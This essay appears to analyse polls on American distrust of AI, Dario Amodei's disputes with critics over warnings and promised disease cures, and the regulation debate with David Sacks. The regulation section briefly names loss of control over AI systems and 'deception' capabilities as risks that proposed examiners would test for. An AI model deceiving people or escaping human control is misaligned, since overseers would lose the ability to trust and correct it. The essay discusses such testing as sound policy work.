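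Gallup asked, in wording published by Bentley University, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The share answering "a lot" or "some" fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. The question covers every business that uses AI, so people could have been thinking of their employer or insurance company rather than Anthropic.

The Quinnipiac figure that Fortune cited, on how few Americans usually trust AI, measures trust in AI's accuracy. It is the easiest figure to mistake for evidence of Amodei's crisis of trust. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers phoned 1,397 adults in March and asked how often they could trust "the information generated by AI". Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a fact could sensibly answer "some of the time" and still think well of the company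 that made it.

The answers had also hardly changed since April 2025, while the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Doubts about accuracy therefore probably don't explain why opinion got worse.

The CNBC poll did cover Amodei himself. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and named nine executives. Most respondents distrusted all nine. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%, while 81% distrusted Alex Karp of Palantir.

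CNBC published findings from the survey on 13 August, two days before Amodei's posts, although The News International reported the result for him on 29 August. The survey therefore doesn't measure how young people reacted to the exchange. It may not be good evidence of how they saw his warnings either, because someone who had never heard of Amodei could reasonably say they didn't trust him. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 6% of adults use Claude.

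### The reasons people give

Pew found in 2021 that job losses were already among the main reasons for concern about AI. By June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

The timing of this rise gives Baker some support. Amodei made his forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs in May 2025. Quinnipiac found that 56% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities a month before the forecast and 70% ten months after it. But Gallup, which asked a similar question, had already found 75% before 2025 and found only a small rise, to 79%, in 2026. Amodei may have added to this fear, but he can't have created it, because most Americans already had it.

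Quinnipiac also found that only 30% of workers were worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete. If people worry more about the job market than about their own jobs, they probably got much of that worry from the news or from other people. That news includes layoffs as well as executives' forecasts. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI. Axios wrote that alarming predictions were "clearly influencing the bad vibes", but its poll didn't test this.

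Many of the public's other worries have little to do with anything Amodei is known for. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how Americans expect AI to affect 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. Expectations were worst for privacy, where 69% expected harm, and children's safety online, where 61% did. Americans were complaining about both long before chatbots, mostly because of social media. This supports Amodei's view that AI inherited its bad reputation. The centre didn't ask about catastrophe, so its results don't show how that fear compares with the others.

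The polls on data centres have a similar gap. In Quinnipiac's survey, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and 24% supported it. Interviewers then read opponents three possible reasons, and 72% said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64% said water use was and 41% said noise was. Opponents could not choose fear of AI or distrust of the company as a reason.

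The list may also have suggested objections that people didn't already have. Going by Quinnipiac's figures, about 47% of all adults opposed a data centre partly because of electricity costs. But in an Annenberg centre survey of Americans in the weeks before, only 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility bills. The two questions differ, so the gap is only a hint that the list influenced the answers, but an objection people accept from a list may not be the one that first turned them against the project.

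The Annenberg centre has better evidence about data centres, because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults between mid-February and mid-March 2026 and 1,320 between mid-June and mid-July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance.

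That is a serious problem for Baker's argument. In those four months the campaigns against data centres gained a great deal of support while people became no more pessimistic about AI, so growing fear can't explain the increase in support. Existing fears could still have helped, for example by making people more receptive to campaigners.

The survey also measured dislike of AI and opposition to data centres separately. In the summer, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of the non-users and 60% of the heavy users opposed data centres in their area. Persuading people to like AI might therefore do little to make them accept local data centres.

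### Experiments with warnings

Unlike a poll, an experiment can separate the effect of a warning from that of everything else people have seen and heard. Researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about immediate harms.

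So Baker is right that such warnings can frighten people. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems. A person can worry about catastrophe without rejecting AI or opposing a data centre. An experiment with a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of interviews and viral clips.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people react to forecasts of job losses, which are closer to Amodei's best-known warning. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that the technology was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the distant dates. ScienceBlog reported that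 the 2060 forecast produced more worry about job losses, and that support for retraining or a basic income barely changed.

Menon called people's beliefs about automation "stubborn". If so, one more forecast from Amodei wouldn't change many minds. But the forecasts in the experiment came from unnamed experts, and the researchers didn't test how much the forecaster's credibility matters. A forecast from the head of a company building the technology might alarm people more, or they might dismiss it more easily because he has a product to sell.

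Another experiment is more favourable to Baker. Researchers in the United States and Britain randomly assigned 2,000 managers to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, its potential to replace workers, or an unrelated topic. The video about replacing workers reduced the managers' willingness to adopt AI and recommend it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a single video. If the answers follow a bell curve, an average manager would fall to about the 33rd percentile.

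The managers were deciding whether to bring AI into their own workplaces, where they might have to dismiss people they knew, so the effect on ordinary voters could be much smaller. But the experiment shows that information about job losses can turn people against using AI as well as worry them.

The same experiment also counts against Baker's remedy. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, though it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to recommend it. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) reports that students repeatedly booed graduation speakers who praised AI that spring, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A few ceremonies don't measure public opinion, but they are a reason to doubt that the industry only needs to sound more cheerful.

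Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, looked for arguments that would make people worry about catastrophic AI risks. In the first round, it cited warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk by name and argued that people should be worried because the men who run the AI companies were. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. The new script had a sizable persuasive effect.

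The comparison is imperfect because the two rounds took place weeks apart and people had also been hearing about the break-in from the news. Still, the result counts against the messaging claim, since the warnings failed with conservatives even though a professional firm had chosen them to be persuasive. Yet in the Annenberg survey, opposition to data centres rose by 15 points among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, and by 12 among Democrats. Something other than executives' warnings probably caused the shift among Republicans.

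None of these experiments tested Amodei's honesty claim. To test it, researchers could show people the same executive admitting the risks, avoiding the subject or talking mostly about benefits, and then ask separately what they thought of him and of AI. The claim that distrust of AI comes from decades of disappointment with companies and governments is even harder to test this way, because researchers can't randomly assign that experience.

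### Comparing the two explanations with the data

Without such experiments, we can compare what we would expect to see if each explanation were true. In the comparison below, the first explanation is that warnings are a major cause, and the second is that old distrust is the main cause. This distinguishes the two more clearly than Baker and Amodei did.

| What to compare | If warnings are a major cause | If old distrust is the main cause |
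|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dislike jumps after prominent warnings | Dislike is high from the start and changes slowly |
| People who have heard the warnings | They dislike AI more than similar people who haven't | Hearing the warnings makes little difference |
| Trust in other industries | AI companies do worse than the rest | AI companies do about as badly as the rest |

The timing doesn't strongly support either explanation. Old distrust doesn't by itself explain the 14-point jump Pew recorded between December 2022 and August 2023. A warning might, since Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two weeks before the December survey, so in the same months millions of people were discovering for themselves what AI could do.

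Later surveys are harder for Baker to explain. AI executives kept giving warnings, but the overall level of concern in Pew's surveys stayed flat for three years. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. If the warnings had been steadily turning people against AI, both figures should have risen.

The second comparison would help most, but the polls only roughly indicate who has heard the warnings. Quinnipiac asked people how much they knew about AI. Half of those who said "a great deal" were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said "hardly anything". That fits the idea that people who hear more about AI fear it more. But the first group was also far more likely to be excited about AI, by 44% to 12%, so their knowledge seems to have strengthened both feelings.

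The Annenberg survey suggests the opposite. Heavy users of AI were much more likely than non-users to have heard a lot about it, and much less likely to think it would harm the country. They may have started using AI because they already liked it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) likewise found that Americans' concern about AI was linked to whether they had used a system like ChatGPT, as well as to their trust in science, attitude to caution and innovation, and gender. Users and non-users differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of having heard Amodei.

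The third comparison favours Amodei most. For its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Morning Consult asked roughly 1,000 Americans in May whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Each group's score is the share who trusted it minus the share who distrusted it. AI companies scored −14, which is poor but better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22), Hollywood (−27) and the federal government (−28). On balance, people trusted only themselves, their families and their friends. If warnings had given AI companies a uniquely bad name, those companies should have scored near the bottom.

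The question was about using AI, though, so dislike of the technology could have lowered everybody's score. People also trust some groups more than others. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15% of the Americans Anthropic polled trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, but 43% trusted independent experts.

Morning Consult also found that people earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a score of +11, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. Both groups can hear the same warnings. Stewart and Tanner report that 34% of workers earning $100,000 or more use AI, compared with 9% of those earning under $30,000, so better-off people may have more to gain from it. They may also trust institutions more generally, which would fit Amodei's explanation just as well.

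Young people's views are the hardest for Amodei to explain. Stewart and Tanner write that confidence in technology firms has fallen more over the past decade than confidence in other institutions, and they cite a 2023 analysis showing that the youngest Americans lost it fastest. Yet in Pew's surveys, young people were the age group least worried about AI every year from 2021 to 2025, and only in 2026 did a majority of them become more concerned than excited. If their distrust of technology firms had simply carried over to AI, they should have been the most worried from the beginning.

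The biggest change for young adults was in the outlook for jobs. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Axios notes that hiring of young white-collar workers had slowed, though AI may not be the reason. Amodei's forecast was about the same jobs they were applying for. Old distrust may have made them quicker to blame the AI companies, but the bad job market and the frightening forecast probably both contributed to their change of mind.

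Comparisons between countries give Amodei a little more support. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that about half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, as in the United States. The median across 25 countries was 34%. Italians and Brazilians are less likely than Americans to have watched Amodei's interviews, so other things can evidently produce the same level of concern. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and also found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, even though most people knew little about the technology.

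An opinion column in The Manila Times (2026) attributes differences between countries in attitudes to AI to trust in government. It cites an Edelman survey in which at least half of respondents in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden agreed with a statement of trust in their government. People in all four countries are more excited about AI than Americans are. That fits the trust diagnosis, but four countries are a small and convenient selection. India and Nigeria are also much poorer than the United States, and people there may hope for more from any new technology.

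## Would real benefits win the public back?

No AI company had cured a major disease by December 2026, so pollsters couldn't check whether a cure would make people trust the industry. Commentators had to look to other industries to judge Amodei's claim that real benefits would win the public back, and one of his critics chose the obvious comparison.

### The trouble with drug companies

Angel Brodin, an applied AI architect at OpenAI, replied to Amodei that the pharmaceutical industry has delivered vaccines, antibiotics and targeted drugs and is still among the least trusted industries. She expected people to judge AI companies on much more than breakthroughs: what they charge, who can get the product, how they lobby, what they hide, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. The Next Web reported her reply without naming her, and 辰辰 gave her name.

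Brodin works for Anthropic's main rival, but her objection applies just as much to OpenAI. Neither article cited a poll to support what she wrote about drug companies. Her argument holds even if they don't rank last in public trust, as long as they are much less trusted than they would be if saving lives were enough to earn it.

Amodei's post mentioned a hepatitis C cure that came too late for his father, which 辰辰 identifies as sofosbuvir. It was a medical triumph, but Gilead launched it in the United States in 2013 at $84,000 for a course of treatment, and a Senate committee investigated the price. If an AI company cured a cancer and charged that much, many people would decide that it had indeed found a new way to screw them over.

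The comparison suggests that a cure could win customers but not trust, since people who dislike the drug industry still take its pills. Results may still help, because people might trust drug companies even less if the drugs didn't work.

Other critics wanted things that AI companies could provide sooner. *Face au scepticisme croissant envers l'IA* mentions transparency, access and accountability, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, wanted the technology to be open. Anthropic could publish more about its lobbying or prices next month, whereas a new drug takes years to develop. So even if Amodei is right that a cure would win the public back, he hasn't shown that the industry has to wait for one.

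It is also hard to say when anyone would have "actually" cured cancer. The Argument, an American magazine, asks whether a cure would mean that the disease could never come back, or that people who had been ill were as likely to be alive five years later as people who hadn't. Cancer is many diseases, and doctors will probably get better at treating them one at a time, so there may never be a day when the public notices that an AI company has kept its promise.

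### Results or advertising

Amodei could accept nearly everything Brodin wrote. Amodei mentioned curing cancer to explain why he didn't want "a glitzy marketing campaign". His point requires only that a cure would do more for trust than an advertisement about a cure, which hardly anyone would dispute.

凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the American technology publication The Information, describes a closed meeting that Anthropic held with investors and advisers earlier that year. A director suggested an image campaign about AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery, like the ones Microsoft and Facebook had run in their heyday. People who were there recalled that Amodei refused on the spot, saying that companies used to do that but the stakes were more existential this time.

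This defence works for the comparison with advertising, but Amodei went further. In the passage Willison copied, Amodei called a cure "the thing that will work" and did not mention prices or lobbying.

When the comedian Russell Brand drew attention to Amodei's remarks, Elon Musk replied, "AI will do it", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says ‘AI Will Do It’*. Amodei had just complained that people no longer believe that promise.

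### Selling shares in the future

Backers hoped the share listing would value Anthropic at $2 trillion, about 31 times its annualized revenue. The Next Web thought that valuation rested almost entirely on what the technology would do later. As his company prepared to sell shares on the promise of big benefits, Amodei was admitting that those benefits hadn't arrived.

The listing gives people a reason to discount whatever he says about future cures, because he and his shareholders profit if investors believe him. That doesn't make the admission insincere, and if anything, it was an awkward thing to say weeks before the listing.

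辰辰 distinguishes between Anthropic's business customers and the general public. Businesses already pay the company for programming, document work and other services, so it has delivered something to them, but it hasn't kept its promises to everyone else. Its shareholders could do very well for years before any patient benefits. Collins made a similar complaint in TechRadar, writing that ordinary people had received little in return.

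In late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as publicly listed and worth $1 trillion. That was half what its backers had hoped for and only slightly more than private investors had valued it at in May. Investors were also buying a fast-growing software business, so the price doesn't show what they thought of the medical promises.

### The early glimmers

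That autumn Anthropic published several results in biology and medicine that could count as the "early glimmers" Amodei had hoped for.

The first came on 17 September, when Anthropic reported in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that Claude had sped up more than 30 of the open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules. The work took Claude just under four weeks, and the models ran about four times as fast on average. Anthropic had earlier shown that Claude could design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, for instance to block it or deliver something to it. But it had let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, more than most protein designers can afford.

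Anthropic gave the faster code away. It also announced a design competition with up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 proteins. This is a fairly good answer to Brodin's question about who shares the benefits, although few people outside a laboratory will hear of it.

Six days later, the company introduced its own biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude agents, with only high-level direction from scientists, found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic points out that CRISPR also began as an oddity in bacterial DNA. Scientists first saw those repeats in 1987, but regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR medicine until 2023. Anthropic hopes that AI will make such gaps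 much shorter, but this discovery can't yet show whether it will.

The enzyme also got a mixed reception. Two weeks after the announcement, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that people were already arguing about it.

On 27 October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reported on partnerships with six organisations, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, and on the company's own search for drugs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic admitted that Claude will have to improve further before AI can do what the company hopes in medicine. In *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, Udinmwen (2026) highlighted the result most relevant to cancer, in which scientists using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,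 made components of a cancer therapy 70% smaller and raised cell activity tenfold.

Amodei kept the modest version of his promise. Faster tools, an unexplained enzyme and a better component for a therapy fit his word "glimmers". None is a treatment that a doctor can prescribe, but it would be surprising if one had appeared in three months.

Some of the work will be hard for the public to see even if it succeeds. Cutting document review by 89% saves a drug company time and money, but patients will notice only if the medicine arrives sooner or costs less. Bristol Myers Squibb will sell any drug that Anthropic helps it develop, so Anthropic would be delivering its benefits through the industry that Brodin used as her example of achievement without trust. If Anthropic developed its own drug for children with muscular dystrophy, that would be a much clearer test of Amodei's idea, though Anthropic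 would have to decide what to charge.

That decision will matter to investors too. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents the drug work as a medical hope and, according to the experts it consulted, a potentially lucrative business. There is nothing wrong with being both, but Brodin lists prices and the division of the gains among the things people judge, and those are where making money is most likely to conflict with keeping the public's trust.

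### "Relics of the past"

Anthropic released its roadshow video for investors on 10 November. It runs for about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, but one sentence got most of the attention. Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

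Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reported that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called this impossible. Marcus (2026) gathered many more replies in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, but he was collecting criticism, so his selection can't show how medical opinion as a whole divided. Still, some of the people he quotes are enthusiastic about AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is "very optimistic" about what AI can do for health, also thought curing all these diseases in ten years was impossible. Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, said it would be amazing but was "not likely", and expected steady, incremental progress.

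Their main objection is that new drugs take years to reach patients. Shrivastav explains in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that a drug usually takes 10 to 12 years to develop, and that laboratory work, animal tests, human trials and regulators' reviews account for much of that time. AI can find a promising molecule quickly, but researchers still have to test it in patients and wait for the results. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, wrote that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. To make four kinds of disease relics by 2036, researchers would need most of the necessary drugs in trials within the next few years.

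A second objection is that biologists don't know enough. Ricks called the map of biology "still largely a blank page". Rich Law, another of the critics in Marcus's collection, estimated that data exists for less than 1% of biology. If that is right, a more capable model won't help much until somebody has done the experiments. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, had a more practical complaint. Shrivastav reports that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI firms on analysing 10,000 compounds, and that none independently produced a viable drug. That record is discouraging, but it reflects those firms' systems, and AI has been improving quickly.

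Drug executives have their own reasons to doubt that a software company will overtake them, but the point about trials doesn't depend on their motives. Amodei had made it himself, and 辰辰 notes that he has written that physical experiments take time, some fields lack data and regulation slows clinical trials. In August the biologist Keith Robison had already described talk of curing most diseases in five to ten years as magical thinking and cruel to patients.

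The November forecast was also bolder than the one in Amodei's 2024 essay. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), the essay's timetable depended on the arrival of powerful AI, and he had set a different goal for each disease. In the video he predicted the same outcome for all four by the same deadline. Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which Constantin quotes. They wrote that AI was "potentially curing" such diseases and could bring cures "within reach".

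### The August test

By November, while selling shares, Amodei was making a promise much like the one he had called a cliché in August. He did so even though he believed that most people find such talk deceptive and had said that results would change their minds.

The reaction was much as he had predicted. *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026), from the Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica, reports that the scientific community answered him with "señora, suélteme el brazo" ("lady, let go of my arm"), a joke about shaking off a pest. Several people in Marcus's collection compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. One of them, Alheli Picazo, wrote that the more fantastical such promises become, the stronger the case against trusting the people who make them.

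The comparison with Holmes is unfair. A jury convicted her of defrauding investors about what her machines could already do. Amodei was making a forecast, which he qualified with "I think", and anyone can see that cancer has not been cured.

A better defence of Amodei is that investors are entitled to know what a company is for, and that since at least 2024 he has believed roughly what he told them. If he is obliged to be honest about his fears, the same applies to his hopes. He also didn't tell investors that the forecast would win the public over. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes the next part of the clip, where Amodei says that the company that "gets the risks right" will have the "license to operate" and the trust of society. This also partly answers Brodin, because Amodei was now saying that people judge a company on its conduct as well as its cures.

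On balance, though, it was the kind of promise he had criticised. His sincerity doesn't change that, since in August he was talking about how the promise sounds to other people. It also reached people beyond the original audience, because Anthropic put the video online, and one post of the clip had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus copied it. Laboratory work was under way, which makes the promise more respectable, but nothing Anthropic had published by then came close to supporting a ten-year deadline for four of the hardest problems in medicine.

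The November remark that a company needs society's trust before it can "build the benefits in the right way" also complicates the August claim that trust would follow once a company delivered achievements. Both could happen gradually, with small results earning enough trust for bigger projects. But if towns refuse the data centres that Anthropic says it needs to cure diseases, it can't use the cures to persuade them.

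Reece, a software developer, called the argument about risks the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had seen. He still doubted it would work because, like Baker, he worried that too much "doom and gloom" would leave people trusting no AI company. But the roadshow clip was also a small test of Baker's remedy. It was about the end of cancer, unlike the gloomy clips Amodei had complained about, and people on X mocked him as it spread. They aren't a representative sample of the public, and Baker could fairly say that he had wanted believable optimism. Even so, the reaction shows that cheerful claims can also damage a company's credibility.

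The forecast may also make it harder for Anthropic to get credit for what it does achieve. A treatment for a rare muscular dystrophy would change some children's lives, but it would look small beside a promise to abolish heart disease. Kirchuk thought advanced cancer could realistically become a chronic illness, as HIV now is for many people. That would be a great achievement, but it would still fall short of the standard Amodei set in the video.

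## How did commentators judge the argument over regulation and power?

Amodei's first post was about regulation, and much of the technology world argued about that rather than about cancer or trust. David Sacks replied to the post nine times, according to the Japanese site TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder, a technology publication.

Sacks had been attacking Anthropic's politics since at least October 2025, when he was still the White House's AI czar and accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). By August 2026 he was co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026), so his opinion of regulators carried more weight than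 most people's.

### A "DMV for AI"

Sacks expected any agency that tested AI to have queues like those at America's DMVs. Kahn quotes his prediction that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints".

Sacks worries about delay because he thinks America's lead over China is short. In June he put it at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks took this as confirmation and wrote, "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

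But by his own figures, a short review would reduce the lead by less than he implies. Under the plan Amodei endorsed in August, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. A developer can train its next model while examiners test the current one, so reviews would reduce the lead by about a month in total, not by a month for each model.

A real queue would be worse, and there is some reason to expect one. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that few people can test frontier models properly, and that those who can increasingly work in the private sector.

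But the government was already delaying models without such an agency. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that American export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. The interruption at Anthropic lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Sacks was comparing a regulator with no regulation, but in the summer of 2026 officials were regulating AI companies and making up the rules as they went along.

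### The body that Amodei endorsed

Sacks's joke fits Anthropic's own proposal better than the one Amodei praised in August. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* based its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The government could block a release if the testers found unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

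In the same essay he complains that medical regulators are slow. New drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the approval process, and he expects AI's discoveries to "jam or overload" it. He would loosen the rules for drugs and tighten them for AI. That is consistent if he thinks AI is more dangerous, but his own complaint about drug approval makes it hard for him to dismiss Sacks's fear of queues.

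In August, Amodei devoted one sentence to Demis Hassabis's alternative, a "FINRA-like entity". The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains how Hassabis would adapt the FINRA model. The leading AI labs would fund the new body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would use capability tests to decide which models count as frontier. Companies would submit those models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, the government could require them for any model distributed in the United States. Examiners would look for dangerous cyber, biological and "deception" capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

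Sacks had said in July that this idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. He and Amodei had both spoken well of the same institution within about a month. Kahn reported Sacks's approval at the time but didn't mention it in August, when it would have been a good answer to the DMV joke.

It is also an odd preference for somebody who fears regulatory capture, because a regulator funded by the industry is an obvious candidate for it. Kahn lists the complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks the fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted".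 FINRA labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

Amodei's support is also a little awkward, because he had told *60 Minutes* the previous November that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies having to govern themselves (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis's body would be more independent than self-governance, but its first stage is voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs a safety research organisation, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

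### Exemptions for smaller firms

Amodei's main defence against the charge of regulatory capture was that his proposals slow the frontier labs and spare their smaller rivals. A company that wants to use regulation against its competitors would normally propose the reverse. The exemption in California's SB 53 is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't intend that law to crush startups.

It is weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. The law's transparency rules cost a company of Anthropic's size very little. An exemption also protects a startup only while it stays small or behind. A firm about to catch up with Anthropic would lose that protection and face the same tests with far less money to pay for them.

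Sacks raised another objection in his replies, citing the Nobel-winning economist George Stigler. Stigler described how an industry acquires regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit, while the public is too scattered to organise. His theory is about whole industries, so it doesn't require one lab to be scheming against the others. Axios reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman broadly agreed on outside testing for frontier models, which makes it harder to call regulation a plot by Anthropic alone. But the three labs could still benefit together, for example if corporate customers began to insist on certified models.

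In October the argument turned to a specific bill, which Sacks attacked and said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He thought the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

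Sacks had a point about "eventually". As computing gets cheaper, many more companies will be able to reach a fixed threshold that only a few giants can reach today. But this is an objection to where the line is drawn, and legislators could answer it by raising the threshold regularly or by using tests of ability, as Hassabis suggests. The objection also brought Sacks close to accepting Amodei's principle that rules for the strongest models needn't burden everyone else.

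Other critics objected to AI companies writing the rules. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column for the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because "Big Business has custody, as the father of the regulations". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published five days earlier in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Exemptions would not answer this objection, because the companies would draft those too.

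### Restaurants, cars and nuclear material

Kahn gave the fullest reply to Sacks in his newsletter, three days after Amodei's posts. He agreed with Amodei that Sacks was offering a false choice, and cited industries that have operated under safety rules for decades.

Kahn began with restaurants, borrowing computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn thought this was less true since California passed its AI law, but still true of federal rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, so regulation evidently hasn't eliminated competition there. Kahn admitted that big chains probably find compliance easier and have more political influence.

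The restaurant comparison answers anyone who thinks regulation always leads to monopoly, but it doesn't show that a small AI company would survive a costly approval process. A health inspection is cheap, and a restaurant doesn't need the best kitchen in the world to attract local customers. An AI company competes with every other AI company at once. If testing takes a month and a team of specialists, a firm with one model and little cash will suffer more than a firm with ten models. Kahn's remark about the chains therefore matters more to the dispute than he suggests.

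Cars are a closer match, because designing one is expensive and a bad one can kill people. Kahn pointed out that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles. He accepted that a few companies dominate carmaking but said regulation wasn't the main reason. He gave no evidence, but the claim is plausible because building factories is expensive with or without safety rules. Amodei makes much the same argument about AI and computing power.

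But American carmakers certify for themselves that their new models meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve each one before it goes on sale. The comparison therefore supports safety standards more than it supports testing before release. Aircraft, Amodei's own example, do need approval first, and two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large passenger jets. The cost of developing a jet may explain that better than the rules do, but the example still won't reassure anyone who shares Sacks's fear of concentration.

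Kahn answered the argument about China by noting that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating how companies made and moved nuclear material. This is his best example on that point, since it shows that a country can restrict a dangerous technology and still beat a rival that has it. But it doesn't support his case on concentration, because very few organisations are allowed to hold nuclear material, and Sacks fears the same outcome for AI. Amodei wrote in June that AI might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, but that current systems called for rules more like those for aircraft.

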